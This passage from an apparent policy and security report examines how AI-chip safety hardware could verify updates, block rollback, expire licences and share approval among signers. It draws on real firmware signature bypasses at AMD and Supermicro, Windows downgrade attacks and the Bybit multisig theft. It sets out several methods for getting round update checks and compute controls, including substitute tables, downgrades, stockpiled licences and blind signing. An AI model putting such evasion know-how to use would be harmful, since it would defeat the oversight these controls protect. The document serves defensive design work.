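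Nvidia's security researchers found this flaw, and Supermicro released a first repair in January 2025. The repair required regions in the table to start at approved positions and allowed only certain regions to count as signed. But the controller still searched the file for the table and used the first one it came to. Ivanov, of the firmware-security company Binarly, found that a file could include a substitute table that obeyed the new restrictions and came before the genuine one.

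Binarly published this in September 2025, together with a similar flaw in another Supermicro product line whose controllers were supposed to be more secure. They ran the signature check in a protected environment, separate from the controller's ordinary operating system, and according to Supermicro's documentation, they had a hardware root of trust to check the firmware at start-up. However, the protected environment ran the same faulty logic, with no restrictions on the table. The start-up check covered only the first program to run, so it did not catch changes to the operating-system kernel that this program loaded.

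Supermicro's second repair required the table to be at a fixed position. It also required the table to list a region at that position, apparently to ensure that the signature covered the table itself. But the controller did not check that the listed region was the same size as the table. In one product line, it also did not check that the region was signed, and Supermicro had removed the restrictions added by the January repair. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* explains that the controller never compared the table it was using with the region that the table listed. An attacker could still have the signature cover Supermicro's table while the controller read a different one.

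Binarly reported the new flaws in October 2025, and Supermicro released a third repair in January 2026. In one product line, the controller now requires the table it reads to be exactly the region that the signature covers, with the right position and size, so any change to the table changes the hash. In the other line, the controller now allows signed regions to start only at the beginning of the file or at the signature. An attacker therefore cannot move or replace any important part of the file without changing the hash.

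*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reviewed the new code and concluded that the gap was closed, after more than a year and three release cycles. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, a public record of one of the last flaws, lists no known exploitation but rates the possible impact as "total".

One of the two remaining weaknesses Ivanov noted is that Supermicro did not change its signing keys, so the signatures on its old, flawed firmware are still valid. The new controllers reject those files only because the files' regions happen to be in positions that the latest checks forbid. If Supermicro relaxed the position checks, as it did in the second repair, the old files might become usable again.

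The other weakness affects the product line with the protected environment. Supermicro put the new checks in the controller's ordinary operating system, which runs them before passing the file on. An attacker who already has full control of that operating system might be able to skip them. Ivanov found no clear reason for the move. The equivalent on the example device would be for the owner's server to check the manifest and send the result to the guarantee processor.

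### Tests for an update verifier

Reviewers of a new update verifier can look for the errors that AMD and Supermicro made.

| Question for reviewers | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Does the verifier use standard cryptography for its intended purpose? | AMD used a message authentication code as a hash function |
| Does the signature cover everything that affects how the device reads the file? | Supermicro's controllers relied on a table they had not verified |
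| Does a single parser interpret the file, both for the check and for the installation? | Supermicro's controllers could read one table while the signature covered another |
| Do all the checks run in the most protected layer? | Supermicro added new checks to an ordinary operating system |
| Can the maker repair the verifier on devices already in use? | AMD could do so only by patching the check again at every start |

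AMD's repaired processors may not fully satisfy the cryptography test, because the replacement is what Google's researchers call "a custom secure hash function". It may well be sound, but a standard function such as SHA-256 has had decades of public scrutiny. The test should also cover keys. Any secret that every device shares will probably leak, so a verifier should need only public keys. Reviewers should check for keys left over from documentation or testing. Supermicro made this kind of error too. Ivanov reports that one of its motherboards used test keys to check parts of its firmware at start-up.

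The simplest way to ensure the signature covers everything is to sign a hash of the whole file, as the approvers do for the example device. Supermicro's table allowed some regions to be unsigned, presumably because they store settings that differ between servers. A safety device could keep such settings out of the update file.

Encryption can create the same gap. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) examines AMD's Milan server processors, which are Zen 3 chips. The firmware's signature covered the encrypted file, but the chip ran the decrypted version. Someone who could change the decryption key could therefore change what ran without invalidating the signature. AMD protected that key with another secret that was identical in every Milan chip. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware against a signed value.

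The parser test is the hardest to pass by adding checks. Supermicro's first two repairs each added conditions on the table but did not settle which table the controller would read. Similarly, CrowdStrike's faulty file passed validation because the validator and the interpreter expected different numbers of inputs. If one piece of code reads the file and passes the result to the rest of the system, two readings cannot conflict. Supermicro's final repair does not achieve this in the product line with the protected environment, where code in two different layers now reads the table.

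A verifier that passes all five tests can still fail on an unprotected chip if someone disturbs the chip's voltage or clock at the right moment during start-up. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenTitan defends against this by repeating important checks and representing "true" and "false" as longer bit patterns instead of 1 and 0, so that flipping one bit can't turn one into the other.

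Developers can easily leave out such defences, or the checks themselves, by accident. MacDonald and colleagues studied 34 security bugs that developers had already fixed in the core firmware of Caliptra, the open-source security block. Fifteen of them involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or a gap between checking something and using it. In one case, the firmware carried out commands without confirming that the sender was allowed to give them. Most bug-finding tools look for crashes, which errors like these may not cause.

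AI tools can now find many of these errors. MacDonald and colleagues gave a group of AI agents a short description of what each project has to protect and from whom, then had them search the code and try to demonstrate each flaw in the project's own test system. Using Gemini 4 Argon, the agents found 17 of the 34 known bugs, compared with 12 for the best single agent. Across Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third project, OpenPRoT, maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs. In five scans with a cheaper model, 16 of 25 issues appeared in only one scan, so a single clean scan is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. An owner who wants to escape the rules can run similar tools repeatedly, at least on an open design.

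### Could a fixed device have avoided this?

In both cases, the update mechanism created the vulnerability. A processor with no way to load microcode would have had no signature check for Google to break, and a management controller with permanent firmware could not have installed a malicious file. These cases are a reason to build safety hardware that does not accept updates, though not a conclusive one.

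But AMD and Supermicro also used updates to repair their faulty checks. AMD repaired its microcode check partly with new microcode, and Supermicro corrected its controllers three times without replacing any. A device that could not be updated would also have kept every unrelated flaw that earlier updates had repaired. For Supermicro's controllers, these included two memory errors that Nvidia's researchers found at the same time as the faulty signature check. Either error could let an attacker run code on the controller.

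AMD acknowledged the decryption flaw in Milan in 2021 but cannot remove it from existing chips, because the flawed code is in read-only memory. The chip will also still accept the older firmware needed to exploit the flaw. AMD stopped issuing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the firmware's version number. The chip derives its attestation key from a secret seed and that number, so an attacker who ran the old firmware could not produce attestations for the new one. However, AMD had prevented firmware from reading the seed but not from altering the fuses that store it, and in 2026 Shen and Qin used this gap to recover the seed and forge attestations for any version. Most of the remedies Shen and Qin propose would change the read-only code or the circuits, so only new chips could have them.

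## How is a device stopped from running old rules?

An owner can keep a safety device on old rules by reinstalling the old version after an update, or by never installing the update. A version counter, which many chips already have, prevents the owner from going back to the old version. But the counter rises only when the device accepts an update, so it doesn't stop an owner who never installs one.

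### Version counters

A version counter is a number that can only go up. At start-up, the device compares it with the firmware's signed version number and refuses to run firmware with a lower number. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) relies on such a counter to add offline licensing to existing AI chips. Signed firmware without licensing code already exists for these chips, and an owner who reloaded it would escape licensing. The factory would raise the counter on new chips. Owners of older chips would raise it when they installed the licensing firmware, then prove by attestation that they had done so. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 lists rollback protection, so that chip probably has the secure memory a counter needs.

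Chips often store the counter in eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can burn out but not restore. If each increase burns one fuse, nobody can lower the count, but the fuses eventually run out. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. A hundred would last about 25 years if the approvers raised the counter every 90 days. Petrie would also burn spare fuses to record which licences a chip has used, and daily licences would exhaust a hundred fuses in 100 days.

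Rewritable memory doesn't run out, but if the owner can write to it, they can save a copy of its contents and restore that copy after the counter rises. Signing the counter doesn't help, because the signature on the old copy is still valid.

Approvers can save fuses by raising the counter only when a release tightens a rule or fixes a flaw. A release that only loosens a rule does not need to block the previous version.

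A counter also makes a bad release hard to undo. Suppose version 9 passes its trial on the example device, the counter rises to 9, and a week later someone notices that version 9 miscounts a new number format. Version 8 counted correctly but can no longer run. Until the approvers prepare a version 10 and collect five signatures again, every device has to run the faulty version or stand idle.

The counter also doesn't block every outdated version. As Petrie points out, a chip can run any signed release numbered above its own counter. For example, if a device has been in storage since version 7, someone could install version 8 on it to exploit that release's flaw, long after other devices have moved to version 9. The expiry date in the manifest limits this, as long as the device has the correct date.

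### The Windows downgrade flaws

In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, showed that an attacker could take over the Windows update process and replace current system files with older ones. According to SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks*, this made a fully patched machine vulnerable to thousands of old flaws, while Windows still reported that it was up to date. SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024) cites an earlier criminal use of the idea, the BlackLotus malware, which in 2023 replaced the Windows boot manager with an older, vulnerable version.

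One component Leviev could downgrade was virtualization-based security (VBS), which protects some secrets even from the machine's administrator. VBS therefore has to resist much the same opponent as safety hardware.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Microsoft in February 2024. BSI's *Microsoft Windows* (2024), a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, collects Microsoft's records of when it made the repairs. Microsoft released an optional block on old VBS files on 13 August. It fixed a second flaw, in Windows Update, on 8 October, though SecurityWeek noted that some versions of Windows needed extra steps. Later that month, SafeBreach's *An Update on Windows Downdate* (2024) described how the downgrade tool could still bring back another repaired flaw on fully patched machines. Microsoft completed its protections for VBS on 8 July 2025, about 17 months after the first report.

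Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) describes a default protection and a stricter optional one. By default, each time Windows starts, it loads a signed policy that blocks old VBS files for that session. The machine can still start if someone uninstalls the update. Administrators can add a stricter policy that puts a lock in the motherboard's firmware. If someone then removes the policy or replaces it with an older one, the machine will not start and shows no error message. Reformatting the disk does not remove the lock, and recovery disks may stop working until the administrator updates them.

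Anyone who can change the firmware settings can turn off secure boot and remove even this strict lock. PC owners need this option in case something goes wrong, but a safety device could not offer it to an owner with a motive to use it.

Some newer versions of Windows also tie VBS encryption keys to the policy version, so returning to an older version makes the protected data unreadable. Safety hardware could use the same method. If an owner reinstalled version 8 on the example device, it might start but would lack the keys to read its stored count or exchange messages with devices running version 9. Microsoft allows a grace period for going back one version, but safety hardware could not, because the previous version is often the one with the flaw.

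### When voluntary updates are enough

None of these protections affects a device that never receives the update. Petrie and Aarne describe the simplest policy, which is to publish signed updates and let owners install them when they choose. This is enough for a device that only reports, because its attestation includes the version it is running. A regulator or treaty partner can therefore see that an owner has fallen behind and respond.

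The pressure to update then comes from outside the chip, as with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person.

Voluntary updates are not enough when the device has to enforce new rules. If the example device's limit is lowered, its owner can keep the old limit by not installing the update. A regulator might notice but be unable to act before a run finishes.

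Voluntary updates can also work if the rules only become looser, since owners have a reason to install updates that give them more freedom. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, describes how this approach could be used after a serious AI incident. New chips would at first block all workloads above a moderate size, and later updates would permit particular kinds. Owners would not have to fear that a future update would make their chips report to the authorities. However, nobody could force them to install a fix for a flaw in the original firmware. Better algorithms might also make workloads below the original threshold dangerous.

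Nothing in the current firmware of existing chips expires, so technical means alone cannot make an owner install the first version that contains licensing. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it, or make installation a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases. Manufacturers could also make installation a condition of the warranty.

### Licences that run out

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. If approvers instead sent the device an order to stop, the owner could block the message.

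In Petrie's 2024 design, each licence contains a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip checks that:

- the identity number is its own;
- the licence number is higher than that of any licence it has used before;
- the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative;
- the regulator's signature is valid.

The chip then records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter runs down as the chip operates. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

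Petrie and Aarne add a minimum version number to each licence to force updates. Once version 9 of the example firmware is ready, every new licence can require version 9 or later. A device on version 8 can keep working until its current licence runs out. After that, the owner must install version 9 or lose use of the accelerator.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each update contains its own lifetime, for example three months, instead of relying on a separate licence. The device tracks this lifetime with an internal clock. The example device follows this model, and a renewal from the approvers has the same effect as a new 90-day licence.

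A time limit built into an update applies to every owner, while a licence for a single chip lets the issuer refuse a particular owner. Regulators could use that power against an owner who had broken the rules, or one they merely disliked.

### A repair signed on day 14

Suppose someone discovers a serious flaw in version 8 on day 0, and the approvers sign the repaired version 9 on day 14. On day 13, the example data centre's owner obtains a 90-day licence for version 8. Nobody can recall that licence, so the owner can keep using version 8 until day 103, 89 days after the repair becomes available. In 89 days, the centre's 12,900 accelerators can perform almost 10^26 operations.

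The approvers could respond to the discovery by issuing only seven-day licences until the repair was ready. Petrie and colleagues want the update interval to be adjustable for reasons like this. But an owner who obtained a 90-day licence the day before the discovery could still use version 8 until day 89, so this would bring the final date forward by only two weeks. How long a flaw remains usable depends mainly on the licence lifetime the approvers chose before they knew about it.

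Shorter lifetimes reduce this exposure, but they make any interruption in licensing more harmful. The table compares four lifetimes. Its figures for the interruption assume that expiry dates are spread evenly and owners hold no spare licences.

| Licence lifetime | Last day for version 8, if licensed on day 13 | Accelerators that stop during a 14-day interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day 103 | 16% |
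| 30 days | Day 43 | 47% |
| 7 days | Day 20 | All, by the seventh day |
| 1 day | Day 14 | All, by the first day |

A network failure or a dispute between the approvers could cause such an interruption. The approvers might also cause one deliberately by refusing to license version 8 from the day they learned of the flaw. With 90-day licences, 16% of accelerators would then stop before the repair was ready, and with seven-day licences, all of them would.

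Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about one month for the first firmware, so that owners install repairs quickly, and longer ones once it proves stable. The approvers might need to shorten the lifetimes again if AI advanced so fast that the rules had to change often. But a one-month lifetime works well only if repairs take less than a month. If a repair took as long as AMD's, the approvers would have to renew the unsafe version at least twice to keep the accelerators running.

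### Clocks and saved-up time

The device must be able to measure time to enforce these dates. A real-time clock needs its own power supply to keep running when the device is off, and the owner must not be able to slow it down or set it back. A cycle counter is simpler because it only counts the chip's clock cycles while the chip is running. Petrie prefers this method because every AI chip can do it. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it can compare to detect tampering. Petrie suggests that the chip should discard its remaining allowance if the clocks don't match.

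However, a cycle counter measures use rather than calendar time. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could secretly leave a chip idle to save up its time. In the example, an owner could store the version 8 licence from day 13 and start using it on day 200. The flawed version would then keep running until day 290.

In Petrie's design, switching off the chip wipes any allowance left on its meter. This makes it harder to save a partly used licence, but an honest owner could lose almost 90 days of permitted use in a power cut. Wiping the meter also doesn't prevent owners from keeping unused licence files. Petrie proposes that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its previous licence before they issue another. An end date in each licence would completely stop owners from saving licences for later, but the device would then need a real-time clock.

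### Delivering licences to isolated sites

Licences can reach a data centre with no outside connection the same way updates do. Petrie explains that, in the simplest case, the owner could email the regulator a list of chip identity numbers, and someone could then carry the licences in on a storage device.

Doing this every day would be a burden. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Licences could come in automatically, but model weights could not leave through the same link.

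A data diode works only if the chip can check a licence without sending anything out. Petrie also describes a method for chips that have no secure memory for recording used licences. At each start, the chip creates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs it. A licence from an earlier start will not match the new request, so the owner cannot reuse it. But a data diode would stop the request from reaching the regulator.

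### The advantage of installing late

Even an owner who agrees to stricter rules may want to be the last to adopt them. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that delays its own updates until other states have installed theirs. The other states' version counters prevent them from returning to the old rules, so for a while only the late state can break the new ones. If the limit fell to 5 × 10^25 operations, a 90-day delay would give the example data centre time for one more run of 10^26, twice the largest run its rivals would be allowed.

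A shared start date could remove much of this advantage. The approvers could sign the stricter ruleset on day 14, require it in every new licence, and have it take effect on day 104. By then, every licence for the old version would have expired. But everyone would keep the looser limit for another 90 days, and the devices would need reliable clocks. A delayed start would not suit security repairs, which need to take effect at once.

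Petrie and colleagues suggest a gradual approach for voluntary agreements, in which owners commit their own devices to a ruleset for a fixed period. The parties could take turns committing a few devices at a time, so that nobody gives up much before the others follow. They could also promise to renew their commitments well before the old ones run out, so that a missed renewal would give the others some warning.

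### What happens when the permission runs out

Aarne and Petrie's basic design locks a device when its installed version expires. This is simple and leaves no old rules to exploit, but a failure to agree on the next update could shut down every device unless some of the approvers had the power to extend the current version's lifetime.

Alternatively, the device can fall back to a baseline ruleset, the irrevocable minimum that Petrie and Aarne discuss. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights.

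A baseline might allow any work on a small enough cluster. If the example device's baseline allowed clusters of 64 connected accelerators, such a cluster would need about 50 years to perform 10^26 operations. The devices would have to verify the size of the cluster and check that its outside connection was too slow for it to be part of a larger one. Petrie and colleagues see little point in restricting very small computations, since malicious actors can almost always find some unrestricted computing power.

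A baseline could also allow specific workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as a common simulation or running a particular model with its safeguards in place. Many chips that only run finished models might then never need a licence. But nobody could withdraw the approval, even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

A flaw in the baseline would be very hard to repair. Suppose the example device's baseline failed to detect when several 64-accelerator clusters were working together. The approvers would normally force a repair by letting the old version expire, but an expired device falls back to the flawed baseline. An owner who was content with the baseline would never need another licence or update. If the approvers could replace the baseline without the owner's consent, they could also replace it with one that permitted nothing, which would make the guarantee worthless.

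Owners could still have a reason to cooperate if a corrected baseline came with the updates they need for unrestricted use. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that up-to-date devices could refuse to share advanced models with devices that cannot prove they have newer firmware. Neither measure would persuade an owner to update if they wanted only what the flawed baseline allowed.

The approvers would also have to decide how much the baseline should guarantee. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline leaves less to govern, while a very strict one is almost the same as locking the device. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very difficult to build into early flexHEGs but might be possible later. The first devices to enforce rules would therefore probably lock on expiry.

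### Thousands of authorisation blocks

A firmware-based licence relies on a few checks to stop the whole accelerator, so an attacker who defeats one may be able to use the chip without permission. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore proposes the thousands of licence-checking blocks that Ansari describes. Each block controls a simple operation, such as addition or data routing, and an attacker would have to disable most blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them.

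To obtain permission, a block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip sends it to the authority, probably through the owner. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

Because each request contains a new random number, the block does not have to record which licences it has used. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about 10^-25. The main design therefore needs neither fuses nor a clock. An owner could not stockpile licence files, but could perhaps build up an allowance by leaving a chip switched on and idle. The authority would have to watch for chips that request more licences than their work requires.

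The blocks contain no rules about AI training, so they have no old rules to run. But they cannot detect which firmware the rest of the chip is using, so the authority would have to check the firmware through attestation before issuing a licence. On the example device, the blocks could reinforce the guarantee processor's ability to stop the accelerator, but they could not count training operations in its place.

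Short licences would limit the use of an old version, as they do in the firmware design, but the blocks would be more vulnerable to interruptions. Every allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. The example data centre has 12,900 accelerators with a thousand blocks each, so after a power cut it would need 12.9 million new licences to resume full operation. If the connection to the authority was also down, the whole site would remain idle.

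Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection, and emergency routes such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. Long licences would not help after a power cut, because the chip would lose whatever remained of its licence. Licence requests also involve sending out about 10 kilobytes of data, which Petrie acknowledges may worry operators of isolated data centres. If the authority permanently lost its signing keys, every chip would become useless. Petrie therefore proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives thieves another target.

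Because nobody could repair a flawed block after manufacture, Petrie suggests putting several different block designs on the same chip. Some could use quantum-resistant signatures, some could use secret keys installed before sale, and some could use no cryptography at all. An attacker who got past one design would still have to defeat the others. But each added design is another chance for a mistake that makes blocks reject valid licences, and such a mistake in any one design could disable the chip for its rightful owner.

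## Who should be able to approve a change?

Whoever can renew a device's permission to run can also stop it, and whoever can update its logic can do much more. They could raise the example device's limit until it restrained nobody, lower it until no large training run was allowed, or make the device copy the models that pass through it. Each of these changes would arrive as a validly signed update, just as a repair would. The main protection is the choice of who can sign updates and how many signers must agree.

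### A single signer

Most hardware has one signer, its manufacturer. For example, only AMD signs microcode for its processors. A single signer can release an urgent repair without negotiating with anyone, but a thief needs to steal only one key to forge an update. The manufacturer may also be reluctant to restrict its largest customers, and it has to obey the courts of its home country.

A government could hold the key instead. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, has wanted something close to this since 2025. Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* reported his plan for rules to stop chips from starting up without the proper export licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports the current bill and denies that the bill calls for "kill switches". But Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According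 to Newsroom America, that bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect.

The agency issuing those licences could stop a chip anywhere in the world by withholding its licence. That power may be acceptable for export controls, which one country imposes on its own products. It would not work for a treaty between rivals, since neither would let the other hold the only key.

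### How many signatures?

The example device accepts an update with valid signatures from five of its seven approvers. Five approvers acting together, or anyone who steals five of the keys, can force any change on every device. Three approvers can block any change by refusing to sign, which leaves only four.

If an update needs k signatures from n approvers, any k of them can force a change and any n − k + 1 can block one. Aarne and Petrie say n − k can block a change, which is one too few. For example, if an update needs five of seven signatures and two approvers refuse, the other five can still pass it.

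The two numbers always add up to n + 1, which is eight in the example. Requiring one more signature makes a change harder to force, but it also reduces by one the number of refusals needed to block it. Suppose that when an update is due, each key has a 1 in 20 chance of being in a thief's hands, each approver has a 1 in 20 chance of being unable or unwilling to sign, and all these chances are independent.

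| Signatures required | Refusals that block an update | Chance that a thief can force an update | Chance that too few approvers sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 270 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 1 in 9.6 million | 1 in 23 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 3 in 10 |

Every rule with seven approvers protects better against theft than a single signer does. If all seven must sign, theft poses almost no risk, but about 30% of updates would fail.

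A failed update may leave a known flaw in place. If the installed version also expires, as it does on the example device, the accelerator eventually stops unless that version is renewed. If renewals also need five signatures, any three approvers could halt every accelerator within 90 days by not signing.

The table is too optimistic if the approvers are not independent. Seven agencies of allied governments might all agree to the same abuse, or seven approvers who use the same signing software might fall for the same trick.

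### The Bybit theft

A trick of this kind led to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a digital wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), the transaction that gave the thieves control had valid signatures from three of the six signers.

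*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how this happened. Bybit's signers used a web page run by Safe, the company that supplied the wallet. The attackers, a North Korean group, broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code. The page still worked normally for everyone else, but when Bybit's signers tried to approve a routine transfer, it showed them that transfer and sent a different instruction to be signed. This instruction replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers had written. They emptied the wallet within 13 Ethereum blocks, which usually take less than three minutes.

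The signers had therefore unknowingly approved a malicious software update. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the altered web page as a malicious update too, so the attackers used one update to get another approved.

The signers also had trouble checking the instruction on their own signing devices. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the hack to both the altered page and "blind signing", which means approving data that the device can't display readably. Even on devices that displayed the separate fields, most of the content would have been long strings of characters. Rivas and colleagues point out that one field differed from that of an ordinary transfer, because it made the wallet run outside code with the wallet's own authority. But Bybit had approved a legitimate instruction with the same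 setting in January, so even a careful signer might have missed the difference.

Requiring more signatures would probably not have prevented the theft, because all the signers relied on the same page. Rivas and colleagues recommend signing devices that show what the user is approving, and a simpler wallet that can only make transfers. They also suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with a fixed policy. Safe has since added a check that each signature matches the instruction submitted with it.

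The approvers of the example device could apply the same lessons. Each should calculate the manifest's hash on their own computer, ideally with different software from the others. Their signing devices should display the important entries, such as the version number and the new limit. This works well for a change from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, but a small screen can't display a whole new program. To check a new program, each approver needs an independent way to determine its correct hash, such as building the program from its source code.

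The device could also wait a few days between receiving the last signature and installing the update, so that the approvers could compare what they thought they had signed with what the device had received. Urgent repairs would have to wait too, unless the approvers agreed on a faster procedure for them.

### Unanimous approval with a way out

Aarne and Petrie propose a basic approval scheme for international agreements that restrict AI chips, in which all approvers must sign every change to the firmware or rules. The approvers would probably be a few major states or groups of states, and the factory would load their public keys into each device. If the approvers could not agree on a new version in time, a smaller share of them, perhaps a majority, could extend the lifetime of the current one.

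The case for unanimity is that major states are unlikely to accept anything less. With k-of-n approval, a group of states could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state outside the group, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect that any major state would bargain for enough votes to block changes on its own. But they also see an argument for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because this could stop one state from becoming too powerful. States might accept this if they didn't know which of them might become too powerful.

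If every approver must agree to a change, the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver allows. A larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant member and takes longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a say without adding dozens of vetoes.

#### Holding the system hostage

If every version expires and every new one needs unanimous approval, any approver can threaten to shut down all the devices. The greatest danger that Aarne and Petrie describe is a state that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any update, which would disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

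Their simple model of two rival states helps show why this matters. Each state can keep to the agreement or be the first to break it and race for a dominant position in AI. Breaking it is unattractive as long as

U × (1 − d) × p < 1,

where U is the value of winning the race compared with continued cooperation, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as p is below about 74%. A state that could shut down its rival's chips might well expect better odds than that.

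The model is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, p has to stay below about 56%. In the model, losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic and could understate the temptation to race.

#### Secretly extending the old rules

Lifetime extensions prevent this kind of blackmail. If any one of seven approvers can extend the current version, the devices stop only if all seven refuse. But an approver could abuse this power too. Suppose all seven approve version 9, which cuts the limit to 5 × 10^25 operations. Approver A then secretly signs an extension of version 8 for its own data centres. The devices there cannot detect that version 9 exists, so they go on applying the old limit.

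One of Aarne and Petrie's three remedies is to require more signatures for an extension, though this makes blackmail easier again. With only three approvers, a majority is two, so any two could refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third.

Attestation is another remedy. Devices would prove that they had installed version 9, and their version counters would stop them from returning to an earlier version. However, a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre.

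The most ambitious remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor. The processor would add a serial number or date to everything it signed, and would not sign an extension that conflicted with an update it had already signed. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

This last remedy works only if every group that can approve an update shares at least one member with every group that can extend the old version. Under unanimous approval this is always true, because anyone who could extend version 8 has already signed version 9. On the example device, though, only five approvers need to sign version 9. If an extension needs two signatures, the other two approvers can extend version 8 themselves. If it needs three, at least one signer must already have signed version 9, and that approver's processor would refuse to sign the extension. In general, the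 number of signatures needed for an update plus the number needed for an extension must be more than n.

Spare keys are another weakness, because a copy kept in a safe in case the main signing machine broke could sign a second update without the main machine recording it. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves an approver signed something. Proving that an approver did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

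#### Accepting the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider abandoning extensions and letting any approver stop the whole system. If advanced AI could affect everyone's survival, perhaps its development should continue only if all the major powers consent. This would be easier to accept if the veto stopped only chips used for AI research. Chips that run finished models, especially in critical systems, could fall back to a baseline ruleset.

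A veto also gives its holder power over matters unrelated to safety. A state could refuse to renew the devices until it won a trade dispute, and the others would have at most three months to decide whether to give in.

### Different thresholds for different changes

If small parameter changes need fewer signatures than a whole new system, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, the example device might use these thresholds:

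| Change | Signatures required | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the current version's lifetime | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| Move the limit within a set range | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| Install a new ruleset or program | 5 of 7 | 3 |
| Change the approvers or these thresholds | 6 of 7 | 2 |

The overlap rule requires four approvers for an extension here. If changing the limit took four approvers but extending the old version took only three, the three who lost the vote could keep the old limit in force.

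Even within a set range, changing a single number can have large effects. If the limit could fall to 10^25 operations, four approvers could halt many of the largest training runs. A narrower range would be safer, such as one that let the limit change by at most a fifth every 90 days.

Setting a low threshold for urgent repairs would be risky, because the device can't determine from a label whether an update is a repair, and anyone planning to install malicious code would label it a repair. Petrie and Aarne allow for approval rules that also depend on other conditions. One such condition could be a proof that the new program permits exactly the same training runs as the old one. With that proof, four signatures might be enough.

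Different changes could also need different approvers. IBM's secure coprocessor let the organisation that controlled an application require its own countersignature before anyone changed the software underneath. Similarly, the example device could require its owner's signature for any update that made it disclose more information. The owner could then refuse surveillance but not a stricter limit. Updates that increase disclosure would be hard to recognise, since someone who wanted to spy on the owner would hide the change inside an ordinary repair.

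### Changing the approvers

Approvers need the power to change their own membership, for example to replace a member organisation that has collapsed or lost its key. But a majority can also use this power to remove its opponents.

Suppose every decision needs the votes of more than two-thirds of the current approvers. Five of the original seven can then vote to remove the other two. Four of the remaining five can remove one more, and three of the remaining four can do the same. Three approvers would then control every device, although any decision originally needed five votes.

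Requiring six of the seven signatures to change the list makes the first step harder, because any two approvers can block a removal by refusing to sign. Requiring all seven would go too far, since an approver that had turned hostile could block its own removal. A long delay before a new list takes effect would also give owners and governments time to respond.

### Limits on future rules

If the approvers can change their own powers, an owner's only permanent protection is a part of the logic that no update can modify. On the example device, this part might reject any limit below 10^25 operations, no matter how many approvers had signed it.

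Broader principles are harder to restrict in this way than numbers. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise rule against favouring or harming particular states. For instance, a rule that slowed down every chip with less than a certain amount of memory would mention no country, but it could affect only one if export controls had left that country with nothing better.

A ratchet, which allows rules only to become more permissive over time, might be a feasible limit. Voluntary updates have roughly this effect, but then no one can force an owner to install a repair. In a stricter version, the device itself would reject any ruleset that forbids something the current one allows.

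The strict version of the ratchet would block many repairs even if the owner wanted them. Suppose version 8 undercounts low-precision operations. A corrected version 9 would halt some training runs that version 8 allowed, so the ratchet would block the repair as a tightening.

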